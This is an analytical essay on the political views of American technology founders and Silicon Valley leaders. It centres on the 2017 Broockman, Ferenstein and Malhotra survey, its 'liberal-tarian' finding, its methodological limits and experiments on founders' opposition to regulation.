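# The political attitudes of technology entrepreneurs and the rightward shift among Silicon Valley leaders

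## Who counts as a technology leader, and how political views are measured

American technology entrepreneurs have been an important source of money and support for the Democratic Party since the 1990s, and their politics drew more attention as their fortunes grew. In the last week of February 2017, a month after Donald Trump first took office, two political economists at Stanford and a journalist surveyed several hundred people who had founded or led technology companies. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* that 75.2 percent of respondents had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 8.8 percent had supported Trump. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google attended Trump's second inauguration, and Elon Musk took a leading part in cutting federal agencies. But Riccardi (2025)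 pointed out in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that the county that covers most of Silicon Valley had just voted 68 to 28 percent for Kamala Harris over Trump.

Some individuals changed sides between 2017 and 2025. But the survey, the inauguration and the county vote also involved different groups of people, and the party someone votes for is a poor guide to their views on taxes or trade. A claim that "Silicon Valley moved right" can therefore be checked only if it specifies which people and which issues it covers.

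### Four populations

Technology founders, meaning people who started or lead a technology company, number at least in the thousands. The 2017 survey drew its names at random from Crunchbase, a commercial database of people in the industry. The median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million from investors. The typical American respondent was a millionaire who ran a company of about 100 employees but was not prominent enough for their political opinions to make the news.

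The billionaires and the chief executives of the largest companies are a far smaller group, and newspapers usually mean them when they refer to "technology leaders". By the summer of 2024, Musk and about a dozen other high-ranking Silicon Valley figures had declared their support for Trump, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books that year. So few people can matter a great deal, but their views are not evidence of what the average founder believes. The group also includes both founders, such as Zuckerberg, and hired managers, such as Pichai, whose presence at a ceremony may reflect Google's need for good relations with a president more than his own beliefs.

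Venture capitalists buy shares in young private companies, mostly with money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families. Most of the companies fail, and the investors earn their return when a surviving company sells itself to a larger one or lists on the stock market. They therefore have a direct stake in merger rules and capital gains taxes. They are also heavily over-represented among the leaders who moved right. According to the same essay, almost all of Trump's Silicon Valley backers in 2024 were venture capitalists.

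Employees are by far the largest group, and they seem to have moved least. The historian Margaret O'Mara noted in *Silicon Politics*, published in Communications of the ACM, that by the 2020 campaign many rank-and-file workers were giving money to the left-wing Democrats Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, while executives held fundraisers for centrist Democrats and for Trump. In 2025 Riccardi found technology workers, but no executives, marching against Trump and Musk in San Jose. In 2017 Google's co-founder and its chief executive had joined their staff in a protest against Trump's immigration restrictions.

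The groups overlap. Peter Thiel, for example, co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and is also a venture capitalist and a billionaire. The roles carry different amounts of power over AI, which matters for the later argument. Chief executives and a few founding shareholders direct the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Co-founders are still the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Tech oligarchs in the US*, a 2026 commentary from OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, lists control of AI models, social media and search engines among the things that set these executives apart from earlier business elites. Venture capitalists can put pressure on a company through their shares and board seats. Employees build the models and can harm a company if enough of them leave, but management can overrule them. The typical founder in the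 2017 survey has no say over frontier AI. The best survey evidence therefore describes people with almost no control over it, and those who do control it are too few to survey.

### Four policy areas

"Left" and "right" each combine opinions that a person can hold separately. Broockman and colleagues sorted these opinions into four areas and wrote a set of questions for each.

| Area | What the 2017 survey asked about | The answer scored as liberal |
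|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Taxes on incomes above $250,000 and above $1 million; universal health care even if taxes rise; federal spending on the poor | More taxing and spending |
| Regulation | Treating Uber like taxis and gig workers like regular workers; how hard it is to fire people; whether rules on business do more harm than good; rules for drones, self-driving cars and internet companies | More rules |
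| Social issues | Same-sex marriage, abortion, gun control, the death penalty | For marriage and abortion rights and gun control, against the death penalty |
| Globalisation | Free trade agreements, American against foreign jobs, the level of immigration, attention to problems abroad | More openness |

They converted each answer to a number from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal) and averaged the answers within each area. A hypothetical founder who scores 0.8 on redistribution and 0.3 on regulation would score 0.55 on a single economic scale that averaged the two. A moderate who scores 0.55 on both would get the same result, even though the founder is more liberal on redistribution and more conservative on regulation.

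For most of the groups surveyed, a group's position on redistribution predicts its position on regulation very well, but technology founders were an exception. Broockman and colleagues propose that this is because of predispositions, which are lasting values that shape opinions on many policies. Each predisposition mainly affects one area of policy. For example, people who put little weight on obedience and conformity tend to be liberal on social issues, and people who admire markets and entrepreneurs tend to dislike regulation. If an industry attracts people with an unusual mix of these values, its leaders can support a mix of policies that neither party offers.

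Support for free trade counts as a liberal view on globalisation here, although Republican leaders championed trade agreements for decades and labour unions on the left fought them. The label fits 2017 because Trump had made tariffs and limits on immigration central to the populist right, the part of the American right that sets "the people" against established elites. A technology leader can therefore welcome a Republican government for its hands-off approach to business and still disagree with it about visas for engineers.

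### The libertarian picture and the Democratic vote

Long before anyone surveyed the industry's politics, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), in *The Californian Ideology*, described them as a fusion of San Francisco's hippie counterculture with the free-market zeal of the computer business. They argued that faith in technology united the two, because people who believed networks were bound to free the individual and shrink the state did not have to choose between the left's hope of an "electronic agora", where all could speak as equals, and the right's hope of an electronic marketplace, where anyone could become an entrepreneur. They thought the right-wing version was winning and that it ignored its own history, since federal money had paid for much of the early internet and of California's electronics industry. The essay gave later critics their vocabulary, but it is thin evidence of what founders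 believed. In an interview with Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Barbrook said that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course in London to do their own research in the Bay Area. They worked from books, magazines and the internet, and their chief target was *Wired* magazine. American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a 2025 essay by a writer who identifies with the industry, doubts that technology was ever strictly libertarian and argues that its people want a government able to build things.

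What companies did supports part of each account. O'Mara notes in Communications of the ACM that more than 80 percent of the early business of Fairchild Semiconductor, from which Intel and many other firms descended, came from government contracts. Executives who professed to ignore politics lobbied hard, and in the 1970s and 1980s they won lower capital gains taxes and sought protection from Japanese chipmakers. Steve Jobs, who said in 1984 that he had never voted, spent two weeks in Congress in 1982 asking for a tax break on computers for schools. In the 1990s, internet companies persuaded both parties to let them regulate themselves.

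In *How Silicon Valley went from conservative, to anti-establishment, to liberal*, O'Mara writes that Silicon Valley's business leaders voted Republican from the 1960s into the 1980s, much like business leaders elsewhere. David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, was a major Republican donor and served as Richard Nixon's deputy secretary of defence. The younger personal-computer generation mostly distrusted Washington and stayed away from it, even though a group of Democrats in Congress praised the industry so often that reporters named them the "Atari Democrats". This changed with Bill Clinton, who began visiting Silicon Valley before he announced his run for president and in 1992 chose as his running mate Al Gore, one of the few members of Congress with a serious interest in computing.

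Ronald Reagan won seven of the nine Bay Area counties in 1980, according to Benton's *In Silicon Valley, Technology Talent Gap Threatens G.O.P. Campaigns*, and George H. W. Bush won one in 1988. In every presidential election from then until 2012, Republicans lost every county in the region by at least ten points. Barack Obama won Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, by 42 points in 2012, and Joe Biden took more than 72 percent of the vote there in 2020. According to OSW, Democrats had their own reason for closer ties with technology entrepreneurs, whose money they found easier to accept than Wall Street's after the 2008 financial crisis.

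County returns show how residents voted, but very few residents run companies. The evidence on executives in this period is mostly anecdotal and mixed. Salon (1996) reported on a panel where Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist John Doerr spoke as Clinton supporters, while outside in the hotel the owner of a small manufacturing company called Clinton a socialist. Three years later the venture capitalist Floyd Kvamme, who was raising money for George W. Bush, told a reporter that the Valley was "about 15% Democratic and 10% Republican and 75% wishing government would go away". The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Has Right Message in Silicon Valley*, which printed the remark, also reported, more usefully, that 40 percent of the committee hosting Bush's breakfast had never taken part in politics before.

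### Surveys, donation records, CFscores and super PACs

Of the usual instruments, only an opinion survey can separate the four policy areas, because it includes questions on each. Its weak point is the response rate, the share of people approached who answer. Broockman and colleagues approached 4,245 founders and chief executives and heard from 691, or 16 percent. Their parallel survey of campaign donors reached 1,152 of 16,400, about 7 percent, which is comparable to telephone polls of the general public. Of the founders and executives who replied, 75 percent backed Clinton. Without assumptions about those who didn't reply, her support among everyone approached could have been anywhere from 12 percent, if everyone who didn't reply opposed her, to 96 percent, if they all supported her.

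Evidence about who did not respond narrows that range considerably. Founders whose companies had closed were less likely to answer, as were the largest donors. The results did not change when the researchers reweighted the responses to correct for these and other recorded traits. But reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded traits, such as a dislike of Stanford professors. Surveys also miss the top of the industry, because a random sample of founders will include few or no billionaires.

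Donation records cover both wealthy and little-known donors. Political committees must report to the Federal Election Commission the name, address, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200 in a year. Researchers and reporters can use these records to add up donations from one company's employees or follow one billionaire's giving over decades. The records miss small gifts and money that passes through groups that don't have to name their donors. They also don't show whether someone gave out of conviction or to gain access.

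CFscores turn the same records into positions on a line from left to right. The political scientist Adam Bonica developed them, and Bonica (2013) released the database behind them, with more than 100 million contributions to local, state and federal campaigns between 1979 and 2012. The method assumes that people mostly give to candidates they agree with, so that two candidates who share many donors probably hold similar views. In outline, the calculation goes round in a loop:

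1. Give every candidate a provisional score.
2. Score each donor as the average of the candidates he or she funded, weighted by the size of the gifts.
3. Rescore each candidate as the weighted average of his or her donors.
4. Stretch the scale back out, since repeated averaging pulls everyone towards the middle, and repeat until the scores settle.

Negative scores lie to the left and positive ones to the right. A donor who gives $3,000 to a candidate at −1 and $1,000 to a candidate at +0.5 gets a score of about −0.6 before the scores are rescaled. In separate work, Bonica showed that the money candidates raise before they take office predicts their later votes in Congress as accurately as a forecast built on their first two years of votes. This is strong support for the scores of politicians but weaker support for those of donors, many of whom give to only a handful of candidates and cast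 no public votes to check against. CFscores also don't distinguish between policy areas, so a founder who wants higher taxes and weaker unions may get the same score as someone who is mildly centrist about everything.

Federal law caps what one person may give to a candidate, so without super PACs a billionaire's donation record would look much like that of a well-paid professional. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, provided that they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate with them. They date from 2010, when a federal appeals court decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* explains that the court reasoned that spending independent of a candidate creates no risk of corruption, so the government has no ground for limiting gifts to groups that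 only spend independently. Individuals, companies and unions may contribute, but federal contractors and foreign nationals may not. Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* adds that the committees must file public reports. Those reports do not identify the people behind a gift when the named donor is a company or a non-profit that keeps its own funders private.

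## The 2017 survey of technology founders

Before 2017, there was little hard data on the politics of technology founders, and people argued mostly from anecdotes. In an interview for Gelfand's *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (2020), Neil Malhotra recalled plenty of talk about what Silicon Valley's elites believed but no hard data. Gregory Ferenstein, a journalist, had however questioned 129 founders and 595 other Americans for a book that he discussed at Brookings (2016). In 2017, he, Malhotra and David Broockman surveyed almost five times as many founders and put the same questions to political donors and the general public.

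### The sample and the comparison groups

Broockman and colleagues drew 8,499 people at random from those Crunchbase listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives. They sent some of them small pilot surveys that allowed open-ended answers, and formed their hypotheses from the replies. They then publicly posted a plan setting out the hypotheses, questions and tests before emailing the main survey to people on the same list who had not received a pilot. Of the 691 who replied, the researchers excluded the 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, which left 603.

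Registering a plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to claim afterwards that they expected whatever they found. In this plan, the researchers predicted that founders would be more hostile to regulation than Democrats, friendlier to redistribution than Republicans, and more in favour of globalisation than ordinary supporters of either party. They also expected founders to be liberal on social issues and to reject a libertarian description of government. The results matched all of these predictions.

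But the plan matches the published article more closely on regulation than on redistribution. The researchers had listed all seven questions in the regulation index beforehand. For redistribution, they had planned an index of eleven spending questions, several of which they never asked, and they wrote that they had no strong predictions about the tax questions. The published index has five items, two of which concern taxes on high incomes. In the plan's opening argument, the researchers did expect founders to favour taxation more than Republican voters do, so the redistribution finding was not a complete surprise, but it was less formally tested than the regulation result.

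The 603 founders were 87 percent male and, judging by their surnames, 77 percent white and 16 percent Asian. Their companies had raised an average of $28.3 million. Only 35 percent were in California, so headlines that present the results as the views of "Silicon Valley" describe the sample poorly.

Broockman and colleagues drew the donors from public records of campaign contributions. They wrote to 8,200 donors on each side, half of them from the top 1 percent by amount given, and excluded anyone with a recorded gift to the other party. This makes the 1,152 who replied an unusually partisan benchmark. About 11 percent of the Democratic donors replied but only about 3 percent of the Republicans, so every comparison between founders and "Republican donors" uses a sample of roughly 260 Republicans.

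The third group was 1,636 members of the public from a commercial survey panel, with quotas for education, gender, race and party. About 70 of them (4.4 percent) said they were millionaires, and these are the people the researchers mean when they write that founders differ from other millionaires.

### How an answer becomes a score

A hypothetical founder answers the seven regulation questions as follows. Each answer is scored from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal), with the answers in between evenly spaced.

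| Question | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Should Uber have to follow the same rules as taxis? | No | 0 |
| Should companies have to treat gig workers like regular workers? | No | 0 |
| Is it too easy or too hard to fire people? | Too hard | 0 |
| Does regulation of business do more harm than good? | Somewhat disagree | 0.67 |
| Should regulation of drones increase, stay the same or decrease? | Stay the same | 0.5 |
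| And of self-driving cars? | Stay the same | 0.5 |
| And of how internet companies handle people's data? | Increase | 1 |

Her points add up to 2.67, and dividing by seven gives a regulation score of 0.38. If she had answered "don't know" about drones, the researchers would have left that question out and divided 2.17 by six, for a score of 0.36.

On redistribution, suppose she picks the strongest of five levels of support for taxing incomes above $1 million (1 point) and the second strongest for incomes above $250,000 (0.75). She picks the middle level for programmes that benefit only the poorest (0.5), somewhat agrees with universal health care even if taxes rise (0.67), and wants more federal spending on the poor (1). Her answers total 3.92 out of 5, or 0.78. Her two scores are close to the founders' actual averages of 0.40 and 0.78.

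Three of the seven regulation questions offer only two answers. Someone with mild doubts about job-protection rules gets the same zero as someone who would abolish them all, so the index measures how often people take the anti-regulation side more than how strongly they feel. Founders scored 0.24 lower on regulation than Democrats in the general public, which is equivalent to the average founder switching sides on fewer than two of the seven questions. That is a big difference between groups in survey research, but it does not mean founders want no rules.

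### What founders favoured and opposed

These are the average scores for the main groups, worked out from the regressions in the paper's appendix. Higher numbers are more liberal.

| Group | Redistribution | Regulation | Social issues | Globalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Democratic donors | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Democrats in the public | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
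| Republicans in the public | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Republican donors | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Of the founders surveyed, 61.3 percent called themselves Democrats and 14.1 percent Republicans. Broockman and Malhotra pointed out in *America's tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (Good Authority, 2017) that Clinton's 66-point lead over Trump among founders was wider than her margins in San Mateo County (57 points) and Santa Clara County (52 points). In the printed questionnaire, however, the question is how people would vote if the election were held that day. The 66-point lead therefore reflects preferences in February 2017, when Trump was already in office, and some of those founders may have voted differently or not at all the previous November.

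On redistribution, 83 percent of founders supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 76 percent supported them on incomes above $250,000. Eighty-two percent supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. Fifty-nine percent wanted more federal spending on the poor, and only 6 percent wanted less. These answers put founders level with ordinary Democrats and clearly to the left of Republicans. Founders scored 0.78 on redistribution, compared with 0.80 for Democrats in the public and 0.91 for Democratic donors. Malhotra's own data therefore do not support his statement to Gelfand that technology elites are more liberal than traditional Democrats on redistribution.

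The claim does hold for social issues and globalisation, at least when founders are compared with Democratic voters. Ninety-six percent of founders supported same-sex marriage, 82 percent gun control and 79 percent abortion rights, and 67 percent opposed the death penalty. Eighty-seven percent thought free trade agreements had been a good thing, and 56 percent wanted more immigration. Asked to choose between protecting American jobs at the expense of people overseas and raising living standards overseas at the expense of some American jobs, 44 percent of founders chose to raise living standards overseas. More than 80 percent of ordinary Democrats chose to protect American jobs, according to Good Authority.

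Founders differ from Democrats on regulation, most of all on labour. Eighty-two percent of founders said that it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should get out of the way, compared with about 30 percent of Democrats in the public. On a question outside the index, 74 percent of founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33 percent of Democrats in the public and 18 percent of Democratic donors. Seventy percent of founders said Uber should be exempt from the rules for taxis, about 30 points more than either Democratic group. Overall, founders were more conservative on regulation than Republican voters and nearly as conservative as Republican donors.

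### Why neither "liberal" nor "libertarian" fits

A group could on average score high on redistribution and low on regulation even if nobody in it held that combination of views, because it contained some orthodox Democrats and some orthodox Republicans. Broockman and colleagues checked for this by asking people to choose among four policy packages. The figures are percentages of each group.

| Package | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) | Millionaires (public) |
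|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9 | 62.6 | 2.8 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Do not regulate tightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 60.1 | 34.7 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 30.3 |
| Regulate tightly, do not tax the wealthy | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Do not regulate tightly, do not tax the wealthy | 19.3 | 1.5 | 74.7 | 3.9 | 27.4 | 28.8 |

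Most founders individually hold this combination of views. "Liberal" does not accurately describe them, because only 17.9 percent chose the standard Democratic set of positions. Fewer than one in five also chose the standard Republican set.

The word "tightly" affects the results, though, because a person who wants moderate rules has to choose "not tightly", along with people who want hardly any. This probably explains why more than a third of Democratic voters and donors also picked the founders' favourite package. The article describes the founders' share as nearly twice that of any other group, but it is about 1.7 times the share among Democrats in the public. Founders were unusual in how many of them held this view, but a large minority of the party most of them supported already held it too.

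"Libertarian" had been the more common label, and the researchers tested it with a statement from earlier work on wealthy Americans. It describes a society in which government provides only national defence and police protection and otherwise leaves people alone to earn what they can. Of the founders, 23.5 percent agreed, compared with 68.4 percent of Republican donors and 5.1 percent of Democratic donors. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023) describes this result as over 75 percent of founders explicitly rejecting libertarian ideology.

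That reads a lot into one question. Among Democrats in the general public, 43.8 percent agreed with the same statement, and it is hard to believe that so many want to abolish Social Security and public schools. Some people probably agreed because they liked the idea of being left alone. The statement is also so extreme that someone with strongly libertarian instincts about business could disagree with it because they want public roads. The answers on taxes and health care are better evidence against the libertarian label. Libertarians object to the state taking money from some people to give to others, and about four in five founders supported such redistribution.

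Malhotra calls the combination "liberal-tarianism". As summarized in Good Authority, it means that government should leave markets largely alone and then redistribute generously. The position is coherent because it treats rules on hiring, firing and pricing as a costly way to help the poor, and taxes and benefits as a better one. An orthodox Democrat would reply that transfer payments do not replace everything a worker loses by not having a union or job security.

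In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics*, Ferenstein argues that founders' underlying belief is a radical optimism about the future, and that they care more about raising everyone's living standards than about closing the gap between people. As evidence, he notes that 80 percent preferred faster economic growth to policies that would equalise incomes but slow growth. The appendix shows that even among founders who identified as Democrats, 77 percent chose growth, against about 38 percent of Democratic donors. This suggests that founders support redistribution for different reasons than donors do. They seem to regard high taxes on the rich as affordable in a growing economy, and might be less keen on them if persuaded that they slowed growth.

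He has weaker evidence for his claim that founders show unusually strong concern about the gap between rich and poor. The figures, 21 percent of founders against 19 percent of Democrats, come from a pilot survey that included 53 founders, so the 21 percent represents eleven people.

### Who did not answer, and what an answer costs

Five out of six of the people approached did not reply, and the founders who did may have been more liberal than the rest. Among those who replied, 83 percent favoured higher taxes on million-dollar incomes. For support among everyone approached to fall below half, fewer than about 44 percent of those who did not reply would have to favour such taxes. A difference that large is possible, but a slight reluctance among conservatives to fill in a questionnaire from Stanford would not be enough to produce it.

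According to Crunchbase's records, founders of closed companies made up about 9.5 percent of the full list but only 2.2 percent of the American respondents. Founders whose companies had been sold or had listed on the stock market were also underrepresented, at 16 percent of the full list and 5.2 percent of the respondents. The researchers suspect that many of the email addresses had stopped working, and they suggest that this would favour more successful founders. That is only partly right, because the survey also missed some of the most successful founders, including those most likely to have turned their shares into cash, and overrepresented people who were still running a private company.

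When the researchers reweighted the replies to correct for these traits, only the founders' globalisation score moved, from 0.62 to 0.60. But the correction relies heavily on a few respondents, since roughly 13 founders of closed companies and 31 founders of sold or listed ones represented all founders in those groups.

The survey measured wealth with a single question, whether the respondent's net worth exceeded $1 million. The answers do not distinguish a founder worth $2 million from one worth $2 billion, so researchers cannot use them to check whether views on taxes change as fortunes grow. The sample was also drawn from a 2013 list, which excluded people who started their first company later.

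Founders also lose nothing by telling a researcher that the rich should pay more tax, and they may enjoy saying so. Broockman and colleagues reply that their results are not "cheap talk" because campaign donations show the same pattern: employees of technology companies and the industry's richest people had both long given more to Democrats than to Republicans. Donations are good evidence of party preference but much weaker evidence of views on taxes, since a donation does not separate one policy area from another. The pilot survey helps a little, because founders there were no more likely than the public to name taxes among their most important issues (13 percent against 16 percent) and more likely to name education and the environment. With only 53 founders, however, it shows at most that taxes were not an overriding concern.

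The choice of taxes is a bigger problem. Every question that named a particular tax on the rich was about income tax, and the choice among four packages mentioned taxing "the wealthy" without specifying how. Founders hold much of their wealth as shares in their own companies, and a rise in the value of those shares does not count as income until they sell. Someone with $50 million in shares and a salary of $200,000 could endorse both income-tax increases in the survey without owing more tax that year. The researchers did not ask about capital gains taxes, which the industry had lobbied to reduce since the 1970s, or about a wealth tax, which became the subject of a California ballot measure in 2026. The income-tax wording is also a little ambiguous. In the printed questionnaire, respondents rate their support for "raising tax money through" income taxes on high earners, and someone could support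 that strongly while being content with the existing rate.

The redistribution result still shows a real difference between founders and Republican donors. Both groups could look generous by supporting redistribution in a survey without paying anything, but most of the donors opposed it. The survey supports the claim that most founders accepted redistribution in principle and would vote for candidates who promised it. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a large tax on their own shares.

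The founders' mix of views, which the researchers call unique, was unique among the groups they surveyed, but those groups did not include a sample of bankers, lawyers or executives from other industries. The researchers acknowledge that they knew of no representative surveys of such elites. Perhaps the heads of large retail companies also like free trade, gay marriage and weak unions. Experiments in the survey and a companion survey of students bear on whether something particular to technology explains the founders' views.

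### The forecast about the Democratic Party

Broockman and colleagues predicted from their results that technology founders could shift the Democratic Party's positions. They drew on a theory that a group which agrees with a party on most issues gains influence within it, then presses it to change its position on the rest. Malhotra gives the example of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions that joined the Democrats over labour issues and helped turn a party with segregationist leaders towards civil rights. Technology founders seemed ready to play a similar part because they agreed with Democrats in three of the four policy areas and their industry was a growing source of money for the party.

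In an interview for Dolan's *Tech entrepreneurs don’t fit the profile of libertarians* (2018), Broockman said he expected the technology industry, as it gained influence among Democrats, to push the party to the right on unions and some kinds of regulation while backing the rest of the party's platform. The survey also asked Democratic donors which groups would gain or lose influence with Democratic politicians over the next 20 years. A majority expected technology entrepreneurs to gain influence, and almost none expected them to lose it. Labour unions were the group that donors most often expected to lose influence.

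The press took up the idea immediately. The New Republic's *Why Silicon Valley is an increasingly bad fit for the Democratic Party* repeated the New York Times' interpretation of the survey, that technologists might undermine unions and steer Democrats away from regulating business. Quartz's *Silicon Valley is a political force, or five of them* noted that a growing wing of the party around Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted to curb the technology leaders, while donors expected those leaders to gain influence.

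That wing did better over the next several years than the forecast implied. By 2023 Malhotra was describing more hostility between the industry and the Biden administration, which had an antitrust case against Google and a Federal Trade Commission more eager to regulate. The party had moved away from the founders on regulation, and some of the industry's most prominent people then left it. Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, suggests that a shift in attitude and policy may have been a major factor in the technology billionaires' hard turn towards Trump. The Argument reports that liberals mostly explain the turn by saying that Biden went too far left, on antitrust enforcement among other things. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, said on a podcast in July 2025 that his party "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley"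 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *One of Silicon Valley’s most prominent Democrats just said the party*).

In a 2023 essay, Malhotra used the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that an unhappy group can either argue for change from inside an organisation ("voice") or leave it ("exit"). The 2018 forecast assumed that founders would choose voice, staying in the Democratic Party, and that its politicians would want their money badly enough to listen. By 2023 Malhotra doubted that the industry could change the party from within, and thought its influence would have to come from outside both parties.

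The researchers correctly identified where conflict would start. They warned in their article that fights over the regulation of labour and product markets might take centre stage among Democrats, and Ferenstein wrote in his Brookings essay that founders fitted uneasily within the party "for now". They have so far been wrong about who would win, but the 20-year forecast about the donors runs until 2037, so the party could still move towards the founders.

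Founders' exit from the Democratic Party would have been difficult to predict from the scores alone. Founders were far closer to Democrats than to Republicans on social issues, redistribution and globalisation, so an average founder who changed parties to escape regulation would have disagreed with Republicans on nearly everything else. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much a person cares about each area, which the survey barely measured. The pilot question about important issues listed 21, including oil prices and wars in the Middle East, but not unions or the regulation of business in general. The researchers therefore could not tell whether some founders cared more about regulation than about the other three areas combined.

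Another possibility is that founders' views changed. Malhotra conjectured in 2023 that people in the industry had moved right on newer issues: pandemic lockdowns and vaccine mandates, the emphasis on racial equity after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, and limits on free speech. He said he had no survey evidence for this, and later reporting does not provide any. When Bill Gates said in January 2025 he was surprised to find a "significant right-of-center group" in Silicon Valley, Fortune (2025) compared his remark with the 2017 survey to show how much had changed. But Gates was talking about his fellow billionaires, whereas the survey's typical respondent ran a private company with about 100 employees.

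## Experiments on why founders oppose regulation

Most of the technology founders surveyed in 2017 were Democrats, but they were nearly as hostile to regulation as Republican donors. They may have opposed it because it cost them money, or because they admired markets and disliked government interference in general. Founders who object out of belief should still oppose rules that affect only other people, while those who object out of self-interest should not.

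However, founders have interests as employers as well as members of the technology industry. They lose if cities regulate Uber like a taxi company, but they also gain from weak unions and easy firing, just as the owner of a restaurant or a steel mill does. Broockman and colleagues mostly tested for the industry interest. If it drove founders' answers, they should defend a technology company but not a florist that does the same thing, and they should differ most from other Democrats on questions about technology. If they held a general view of markets, changing the industry in a question should make little difference to their answers. But the same is true if they answer as employers, so these tests cannot easily separate an employer's interest from a belief about markets.

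### Uber and the florists

Uber uses surge pricing, raising fares when many people want a ride. The researchers asked a random half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to do this on a holiday. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday when demand for flowers is high, a question they borrowed from a 1990 study of Soviet and American attitudes to markets. Because the split was random, a large difference between the two halves would have to come from the change of industry.

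| Percentage who called the price rise fair | Uber | Florists |
|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 93 | 96 |
| Founders who identified as Democrats | 91 | 95 |
| Republican donors | 79 | 95 |
| Democratic donors | 65 | 79 |
| Republicans in the public | 51 | 42 |
| Democrats in the public | 43 | 39 |

Founders approved of surge pricing by florists as much as by Uber, as the researchers had predicted in their published plan. Their approval therefore did not depend on a technology company making the money. However, almost all of them approved of the florists, which left little room for higher approval of Uber, so the experiment could not detect whether founders slightly favoured their own industry.

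The pricing experiment is weaker evidence about regulation because neither version mentions the government. In his interview with Dolan, Broockman said that founders' scepticism of government action "shows up just as strongly" with florists. But a person can think a price is fair and still want Uber to carry insurance or serve disabled passengers. Seventy-nine percent of Democratic donors thought the florists' prices were fair, yet they supported regulation more than any other group in the survey.

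### Changing the industry in the question

In a second experiment, respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with the statement that government regulation of business usually does more harm than good. For a random subset, the researchers replaced "business" with a particular industry. These are the average answers, calculated from the article's coefficients.

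| Regulation of… | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| business | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| the technology industry | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| the financial industry | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| the pharmaceutical industry | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Founders objected 0.28 points more to regulation of technology than to regulation of business. The difference was 0.46 points among Democratic donors and 0.19 among ordinary Democrats, although few people in either group had a stake in the industry, which suggests that self-interest does not explain the founders' response. Broockman and colleagues conclude that many Americans consider it slightly more harmful to regulate technology than other industries, and that founders are not unusual in this.

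That is plausible, but only about 110 founders saw each version, so the comparison is imprecise. Founders moved 0.09 points more than ordinary Democrats, with a margin of error of about 0.27. The data are therefore consistent with both no special treatment of technology and a fairly large amount.

The table also conflicts with the researchers' summary that founders oppose regulation more than Democrats do, whatever the industry. The summary is true of Democratic donors, but ordinary Democrats gave almost the same answer as founders about business and were more opposed than founders to regulating banks and drug companies. Part of the reason may be that people who follow politics less closely tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which would raise the public's scores on all four versions.

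The researchers' third test avoids this problem because it does not ask anyone to agree with a statement. Respondents said whether regulation should increase (scored 0), stay the same (0.5) or decrease (1) in each of several areas. Three were technology products: drones, self-driving cars and internet companies' handling of data. Three were not. The article lists these as finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, although a note on the printed questionnaire suggests that respondents saw a question about new medicines in place of the one about oil and gas. The researchers then fitted this equation to the answers of founders and Democrats, with donors and ordinary voters combined:

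opposition = 0.200 + 0.083 × founder + 0.053 × technology + 0.012 × founder × technology

"Founder" equals 1 for a founder and 0 for a Democrat, and "technology" equals 1 for a technology product and 0 for anything else. When a Democrat answers about a non-technology industry, only the first number applies, so the average is 0.200. All four numbers apply when a founder answers about technology, giving an average of 0.348.

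| Average opposition to regulation | Other industries | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.200 | 0.253 |
| Founders | 0.283 | 0.348 |
| Gap | 0.083 | 0.095 |

If founders were mainly protecting their own industry, the gap should be much wider in the second column. It is only 0.012 wider, and given the margin of error, the true difference is at most about 0.04. This is the study's best evidence against this explanation, although the researchers added the analysis only after a peer reviewer's comment.

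However, the regression concerns the regulation of technology products, on which founders were least unusual. Their average of 0.348 is below 0.5, so more founders wanted to increase regulation than to decrease it, by about 30 percentage points on average across the three products. Founders and Democrats were less than 0.10 apart on these questions, compared with 0.24 on the full regulation index. The regression can't explain their much larger disagreement about firing and unions, because it includes no questions about labour.

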